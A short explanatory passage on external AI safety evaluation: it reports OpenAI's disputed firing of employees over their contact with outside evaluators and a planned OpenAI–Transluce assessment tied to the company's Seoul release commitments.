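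Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Either way, their former colleagues may now be slower to volunteer what they know.

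OpenAI and Transluce intend to start a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. That would bring an outsider closer to checking whether companies keep the promise they made in Seoul not to release models whose risks they cannot reduce enough.
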